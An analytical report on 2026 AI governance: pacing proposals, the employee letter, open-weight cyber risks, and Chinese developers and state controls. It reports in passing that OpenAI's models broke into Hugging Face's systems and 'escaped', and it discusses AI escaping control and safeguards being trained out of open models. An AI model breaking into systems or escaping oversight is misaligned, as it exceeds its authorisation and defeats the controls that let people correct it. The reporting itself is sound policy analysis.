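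Altman repeated his objection in an August interview covered by Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. He said he worries about AI escaping human control, but also that people frightened by that prospect will give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman still wants some way to slow AI down in an emergency, and according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he would leave the decision to slow down to governments rather than companies.

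### An open model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The volunteers who maintain a file-transfer program that runs on 100,000 servers can't afford a professional security review. They download the model, use it to find 12 serious flaws in a week and publish a fix.

Open models are cheap, and users can run them without anyone's approval and analyze private code without sending it to another company. Open models are also less likely to refuse requests, whereas filters on closed models, such as Fable's, sometimes block harmless work. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which used open models to patch its systems during a recent security incident.

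Attackers can download the same model on the same day. They need only one of the 12 flaws, and they can use it before the volunteers finish their work. The fix also helps attackers, who can easily find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If 80,000 servers install the fix within a month, the other 20,000 remain exposed. Some of those may belong to hospitals or small towns with no security staff.

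Zuckerberg argues that defenders will win because they have more compute. Google or a national security agency does have more compute than its attackers, but a small hospital may have less than the gang attacking it. Once a fix exists, the main obstacle is also installing it on every machine rather than compute.

He may well be right about the long run, because new software will have fewer flaws if developers check their code with strong models before shipping it. The danger is greatest in the period between a model's release and the repair of existing systems. Every major advance could bring another such period, since a stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

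If the volunteers got the model 60 days before the public, they could publish their fix and most servers could install it before attackers had the same tool. Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models would give the government such a head start. But someone has to choose who else gets early access, and could easily overlook volunteers who maintain an obscure program. Supporters of open weights are right that a small group of trusted partners cannot repair all the world's software.

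A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back if it has misjudged the risk. With a closed model, it could watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts, tighten the filter or shut the model off. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot monitor it, and the user can train it further to remove its safeguards. Releasing a safer version does not replace the copies already downloaded. A government could order websites to delete the model, but criminals would keep their copies. The signers of the open-weights letter admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

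The danger a release adds depends on what is already available. If attackers can download a Chinese model that is just as capable, blocking an American one does little to stop them and leaves defenders with less choice. This is the best argument for Huang's position, and Kimi K3 made it stronger. The argument does not apply to the first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability. Some delay is worthwhile to test that model and give defenders a head start, because a month's wait does limited harm and a release cannot be undone.

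The fact that an open release can't be undone matters even more for biological weapons. Zuckerberg thinks this risk calls for humility because there are few precedents, and he would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge. He writes that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That would work for a closed model, which Meta could change or withdraw after the first attack, but if the model were open, Meta could change only its later releases.

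## Slowing down by agreement, and what company staff want

Zuckerberg opposes any policy that would delay American releases by even a month. On July 28, 2026, the day his op-ed appeared, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, joined more than 1,100 other employees of frontier developers in asking the US government to help prepare a way to slow the whole field down. They fear that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can understand or control it. They also think competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, so governments have to make it possible for all of them to slow down together.

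### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

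| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, because it loses its customers and is still affected by whatever B builds. So A races in both cases, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by slowing.

A promise to slow down does not change these scores, so each company still gains by breaking it in secret. Inspections can change the result. Suppose the scores are for one month and the agreement lasts ten. Two honest companies score 30 each. If A cheats throughout and nobody notices, it scores 40. If inspectors catch A after a month and B goes back to racing, A scores 4 for that month and 1 for each of the other nine, a total of 13. A would still gain by cheating in the final month, so the agreement also needs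 a penalty or no fixed end. If self-improving AI could turn one month's head start into a permanent lead, inspectors would have to catch A in less than a month.

The dilemma may be milder if company leaders believe their own warnings. Someone who thinks an unsafe race could kill everyone should prefer a joint slowdown even to winning. In the table, that would lower the score for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2. Each company would then want to slow down as long as it was sure the other would too, and only distrust would keep them racing. In that case, knowing what competitors think helps a great deal. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing the July statement.

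Critics reply that a frightened company can stop on its own. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks told developers to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He added that developers have a selfish reason to be careful, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

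The critics are partly right, because developers can slow down alone for a while without losing their place. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how OpenAI paused some training and stopped work on its next model for a time after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic delayed training a model in November. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei hopes for, would be much harder for one company to survive.

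Companies also risk breaking the law if they slow down together. Holland & Knight explains that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. An existing law on joint research protects such agreements only partly. On September 4, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. But states cannot waive federal antitrust law, so companies that set one up would still need help from the federal government.

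A waiver would help only companies that want to slow down. Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the American Conservative article that quotes him, argues that the result would be a cartel that protects Anthropic from newcomers.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The only request in the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is that the US government back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, also known as recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces the next generation of AI. The signers note that the leading companies believe they could be close to it.

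The signers do not ask any company to slow down now, or propose a law, a danger threshold or a body that would decide when to slow. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who has talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with someone outside the companies to check that everyone complies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

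Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, though OpenAI was more cautious, saying it expects that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

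The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on July 28. It has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, and all but 18 worked for four American companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, repeats staff numbers that the researcher Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day. With these, we can roughly estimate what share of each company's staff signed.

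| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219, apparently Google DeepMind only | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Unknown |

Google's share probably overstates Google DeepMind's, because some signers work elsewhere in Google. The total reached 1,224 within a day or so and later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing among the big American developers.

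More than nine in ten employees at Anthropic, and an even larger share at OpenAI, did not sign. The petition cannot show why, but some may have disagreed with it, never seen it, or feared for their jobs. Others may have found it too weak, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He objected to the opening words, which present AI as a promising technology with an uncertain outcome. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

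The signers are also not a random sample. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, and the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as several of Anthropic's founders. Signing was easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, than at Meta, where the chief executive complained the same day that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A signature from Meta may therefore be better evidence of what its signer believes. Finding out what other staff think would require an anonymous survey of a random sample.

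### What the signers wrote about government and China

Seventy of the signers in the July 28 copy left public comments, all in a personal capacity. They agree much more about the race than about what the government should do. Many describe competition that pushes each company to take risks it would rather avoid. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is contributing to this competition.

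Only a few ask for binding rules. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants "binding regulatory oversight" now because the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary promises. Praneet Rathi, also at Anthropic, thinks an elected US government should run the coordination. At Meta, Prakash Murugesan would give the decisions to a group of scientists, engineers and accountable officials instead of any one company. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with transparency about training and internal use, because voters and lawmakers cannot decide on the pace of AI if they don't know how fast it is moving.

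Others signed despite their doubts about government. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted", because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts what any government might do with such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, hopes the new powers will not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a slowdown put AI in too few hands, and wants to design a better plan before a crisis forces a bad one on everyone. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI cautioned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders can't examine.

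None of the 70 comments proposes state ownership or mentions chip controls, and only three name China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen of Google writes that China has shown it wants to work together on safety, and that the United States should agree to do so. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once researchers in each country see that those in the other also want to slow down. A fourth signer, Dylan Moore of OpenAI, doesn't name China but wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

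The signers therefore include people who would disagree about any actual slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need an international slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". The statement is good evidence that many influential employees want the option of slowing AI development, but weak evidence of how many would use it today.

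### How the leaders came to favor slowing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei, on the same panel, also wanted more time but saw no way to enforce a deal with China. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be mainly between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out. In his essay that month, he wrote that others would build powerful AI regardless. Mowshowitz criticizes this conclusion in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

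Anthropic changed its position on June 4, becoming the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, Axios reports. It also disclosed that day that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In late July, after OpenAI's models had escaped, Altman said developers might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden around these new capability levels". He told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace development and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement.

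On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alignment here means making sure an AI system does what its developers intend. Pachocki's claim is stronger than the July statement because he expects the limit to come soon.

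Six days later Amodei called for a slowdown to begin. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal about those dangers from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop.

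His plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first by itself:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way.
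- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove sensitive details but couldn't remove a finding just because it made the company look bad, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). This is the kind of inspection needed to resolve the prisoner's dilemma. But Infobae points out that Anthropic had promised only to let others monitor it and had not promised to slow down.

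Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that by early December the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them everything an employee would see, because they also wanted to protect their trade secrets.

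Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because of China. Mowshowitz wants to know whether he would support one that included every country, a question Hassabis answered in January. If Amodei's answer is no, an agreement with Beijing would not be enough to change his mind.

Amodei has another reason, which is that a slowdown would delay medical cures. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a two-year slowdown, so it is justified only if it substantially lowers the chance of a much greater disaster.

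### Resignations and fear inside the companies

The leaders' statements were not enough for some employees. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI and had signed the July statement, announced his resignation on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and admitted that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed at Anthropic because he believes it is trying its best.

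Joe Benton, who had also left an Anthropic safety team, said many safety researchers feel that if they quit, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they stay, they may take part in "enormous harm" (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). The companies face the same dilemma. A single resignation changes little about what a company builds, though Coxon's drew enormous public attention.

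On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether following this advice would make AI safer depends on how many people leave. If only a few do, the companies carry on with fewer cautious staff, but if hundreds leave together, the companies lose skills they can't easily replace and much of their claim to be responsible. An employee who follows Bengio's advice can't know in advance how many others will.

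On November 24, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report doesn't give the number of employees who hold these views, so, like the petition, it doesn't show how common they are.

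A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to help build the next one. Development then continues at full speed with fewer outsiders able to see it, though the company may look as if it has slowed down. An agreement that limited only public releases would therefore not address what the signers of the July statement are worried about.

### What an agreement with China would need

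Any agreement would have to limit something that both sides can measure. Amodei suggests a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement and compares it with the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Infobae reports that he places such a deal at the very edge of what is possible. Nobody can count improvements to a model from space, as each superpower could count the other's missile silos. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

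Compute is easier to count because chips are physical objects in buildings that use a lot of power. But the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a stronger one the next. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for, without learning enough to copy the work. They would also have to look for undeclared data centers, including military ones. A fixed cap on compute would also weaken over time. If researchers learned to do the same work with half the compute each year, after two years a company under the cap could do four times as much as when the countries signed.

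The countries would also have to agree on what happens when one of them cheats. A government can fine a company that cheats, but if the United States or China cheats, the main penalty is that the other resumes racing. That works only if the other country has kept the ability to restart quickly.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries would follow. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends preparing first. The two governments would use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and get verification measures ready, while national AI institutes developed the technology for checking compliance. The proposal is close to what the July signers asked for, and it would not commit either country to slowing down.

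The US government has offered less. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed rogue AI agents and cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups. In October, the administration planned to propose a system for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). They later agreed on the hotline that Amodei welcomed in November.

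Trump has rejected anything more. Altman suggested before the September summit that he and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also claimed Xi had agreed to leave things as they are. Xi, however, seems to have favored more regulation, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, which cites Reuters.

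### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

When the July statement came out, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Bessent put it more strongly in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

This is a good argument against an open-ended American pause, but few of the leaders quoted here want one. The July signers asked for an international effort because they accept that no country will slow alone. Bessent's position is also hard to follow. When told in October that executives were asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." If American companies took his advice, they would lose ground to China just as they would under a law, but with no assurance that their American competitors were slowing too.

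Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, so he can begin without China. But a lead of a few months would not give him the extra year or two he hopes for unless China joined in. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing is suspicious of the plan, and the *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

Mowshowitz thinks the danger of losing the lead is smaller than Amodei believes, because staying close behind the frontier is different from pushing it forward. A Chinese developer that learns partly from American models would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down, so it might slow down too, even without a treaty. But Chinese developers also do original research, and nobody can be sure how fast they would go on their own until the Americans have slowed down.

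Both governments could reduce this uncertainty by preparing to verify a slowdown before they decide whether to have one. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the July statement that pacing is an extreme measure the world may never need, and that nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Preparing would not make the United States lose its lead, so Catalini's question is no reason to refuse. But it would require Washington to work with Beijing on AI, which Trump has said he would rather not do.

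## How Chinese developers see their own government, American chips and the race

Bessent and Catalini assume that Chinese developers will keep going whatever American companies do. Those developers' statements in 2026 partly support this. DeepSeek and Alibaba both name AGI as their main goal, and DeepSeek's founder has said little about its dangers. But Chinese developers talk far more about the shortage of chips, the cost of running models and competition at home than about a contest for military power, which they rarely describe.

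### How much weight their words can bear

A Chinese executive who publicly attacked Beijing's AI policy would risk the company's permits and state customers, and perhaps much more. Executives' silence about the government's controls therefore doesn't show that they approve, and their praise for its plans is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Admissions that contradict official optimism, such as doubts about Chinese chips, are stronger evidence, and what a company does with its models is usually stronger still.

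The fullest record of any Chinese developer's thinking is the transcript of a four-hour meeting that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, held with investors in May 2026. It leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of it, and Gelonghui, which carries the full Chinese text, both warn that Liang has not confirmed it. However, a Chinese newspaper reported that an institution involved in the investment had verified the record, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that much of the transcript is real. He thought he was speaking privately, so he was probably franker than he would be at a press conference, but he was asking for money and had reason to sound confident.

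The meaning of Liang's remark about government money also depends on the translation, though neither version is a complaint about state control. In The Low Down's version, he denies getting subsidies, explaining that DeepSeek has to earn its living because "the government won't give me a single cent". In ChinaTalk's version, he is talking about what would happen if the company failed, and rules out a bailout.

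### AGI first, products later

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of profit. He thinks the main obstacle to AGI is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He admitted that nobody has found a method that works.

He plans to build models that help DeepSeek first. Each one should speed up work on the next, which he called "the fastest route to AGI". He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he does expect progress to stop being linear as AI takes over more of the research. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to be able to slow this process. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, but a fundraising meeting is an unlikely place to discuss them, so Liang may still think about them.

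DeepSeek has become more commercial. An earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, described it as the only one of seven leading Chinese startups that had no consumer applications and worked only on research. By May 2026, Liang expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers that year. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive as a listed company just by selling access to its models.

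Other developers mix the two aims. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It also sells cloud services, designs chips and plans 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. In 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing startup founded by Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie, turned to models for programming and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu thinks chatbots are reaching their limits.

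Pursuing AGI and building applications overlap, because a good programming tool also speeds up AI research. Late in the development of Kimi K3, Moonshot used an early version of the model for most of its work on kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a chip.

### Their chances against American companies

Senior people from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on January 10, 2026 (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. He said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

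Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher making his first public appearance for Tencent (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, 2026), was more hopeful. Reuters reported at the time that he thought a Chinese company would probably lead the world in AI within the same period, and that he named chipmaking machines as the main bottleneck.

Lin's low estimate is the more telling of the two because it was unflattering to his employer and to official ambitions. It isn't free of self-interest, though, since it also gives Chinese developers a reason to ask for more chips and money.

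Liang seems to accept second place for now. ChinaTalk thinks he expects the United States to keep its technical lead while China drives down the price of AI, as it did with many manufactured goods. He told investors that China has far too many companies building large models and that only three or four will remain serious competitors. He therefore worried at least as much about Chinese rivals as about American ones.

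### The chip shortage, as developers describe it

According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said the gap with the United States was in resources, not knowledge. He plans to build large computing clusters and hopes to buy chips "at a reasonable price" rather than design them.

He also described a shortage of training examples written or checked by skilled people, which chips would not fix. This labor costs as much in China as in America, and he said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing it. American companies had started earlier, and he thought Chinese ones would need about a year to handle the problem well.

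Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, enough for about two of the 8,192-chip systems that Huawei showed in Shanghai in July. This was fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the transcript is accurate, this is close to an admission that DeepSeek gets American chips in ways that US rules forbid. Liang had little to gain by inventing the claim, which could get DeepSeek into trouble with Washington.

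Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad, and that adapting a model to Chinese chips takes extra engineering. Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei hardware, but his investors asked more questions about this than about anything else.

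These are practical complaints. Liang wants to buy the best chips he can get, and he also wants Chinese chips to improve, so he has reason to welcome both Nvidia's sales and Beijing's support for Huawei.

### What the Chinese state does

The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". The government has many ways to influence a private company, including data rules, technical standards, state customers and access to publicly funded computing clusters, so it rarely needs to take one over. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make the company valuable.

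Registration is the best documented of these powers. Chatbot providers have had to register their algorithms in China since 2023. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. It has 40 items, 23 of them related to AI, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it licenses listed technology for use abroad or sells itself to a foreign owner. It must state the recipient, country, purpose and estimated value on the form.

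The rules treat a model's weights differently from access to the model. Export controls apply to installing a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but not to a foreign customer's use of a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (a connection between two companies' software). The ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source technology and for data centers that Chinese companies run abroad.

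DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the procedure by October 23. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed registering some recent and forthcoming models. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but the Chinese word means registration. The difference could matter if officials later begin to refuse applications. They have already stopped one foreign sale by forcing Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese roots.

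The Chinese government has also invested in DeepSeek. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) cites company registry data showing that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund owns about 0.28 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $146 million at the round's valuation of about $52 billion. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* cites a Reuters report that the state fund was the only outside investor with voting rights and the only one free to sell within five years, though Reuters could not verify this. If the report is right, the fund's stake is too small to decide anything, but it gives officials a vote that Tencent did not get. In November, registry records listed two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors in DeepSeek's next round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek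 Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

The evidence for direct pressure on companies and their staff is weaker. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing published no such order. Nvidia had shipped no H200 chips to China by May 2026 despite American approval, which fits the report, but buyers may also have disliked the American conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. Both reports rest on unnamed sources.

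Reuters found about a dozen tenders from the Chinese armed forces in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders show that the military wants the model, but not that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download it. A US official alleged that year that DeepSeek had helped the military, without publishing proof. *The Cairo Review* sees no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency.

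| Chinese measure | Quality of the evidence | Nearest American measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of chatbots at home | Published rules | Voluntary review under the June order |
| Registration before licensing models abroad | Published notice, confirmed by MiniMax | The June letter restricting Fable and Mythos |
| State shareholding in DeepSeek | Registry records; voting rights only reported | Stakes in Intel and others, but no frontier developer |
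| Pressure to avoid Nvidia chips | Press reports | Licenses for selling the same chips to China |
| Advice against travel to the US | Press reports | None known |
| Military use of models | Tenders; company help only alleged | Open contracts, and the designation of Anthropic |

Beijing's powers over developers are wider than Washington's, and Chinese companies have little hope of challenging them in court, whereas Anthropic challenged the US government with partial success. Still, the most drastic known action against a leading model in 2026 was the US government's June letter against Fable and Mythos. A Chinese company that received a similar letter probably could not object publicly, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

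The two governments also control different things. Washington's letter stopped foreigners from using two closed models, but the US no longer has a published rule on exporting weights. China's draft would let foreigners use models online and would set a procedure for exporting the weights.

*The Cairo Review* expects Beijing to go further only under unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan, a serious misuse of a model, or a company that became indispensable and resisted guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions. The greater danger for China may be that officials gradually add so many demands that the best researchers leave and the companies fall behind.

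### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, as businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, says K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company offered K3 through its own services immediately and promised to release the weights by July 27.

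The British and American testing institutes examined K3's hacking ability before its weights were released and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

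So K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders, so one success in ten shows only that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Its launch announcement warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but the list of limitations does not mention misuse. In July, Moonshot seems to have been thinking mainly about product quality.

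The license reflects more concern about competitors. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* in the newsletter Data Points, the license places commercial obligations on companies that sell K3 as a service, which open-weight licenses traditionally do not. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips. Few users own such a system, so most people who want K3 must rent it from Moonshot or another cloud company. The license therefore covers the companies that could take most of Moonshot's revenue.

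Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government publicized the model as a local achievement in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

### The removal of cyberattack data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more cautious three months later, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used in training, while keeping the model's general programming skills. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* in The Indian Express, the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

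On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The Next Web reports that the previous model scored 33 percent. By these figures, the filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

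Moonshot's rule is also relative to the frontier, so if closed American models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open model without breaking its promise. But the same ability can do more harm in an open model, because Moonshot cannot monitor downloaded copies.

Caution was probably not Moonshot's only motive. A week before the announcement, Beijing's draft list had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have filtered the data before the proposal, because the model was already trained. But officials had been preparing the list since the first half of the year and had consulted companies, so Moonshot may have expected the rule and built a model that would comply. Either way, it accepted a lower score on a test of a valuable skill despite fierce competition, which is better evidence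 of concern than a statement would be.

### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 and kept its weights private, but promised open versions of smaller models in the series. Alibaba, too, filtered material on cyberattacks from the training data, and it added protections meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*). Tencent had taken similar steps on security.

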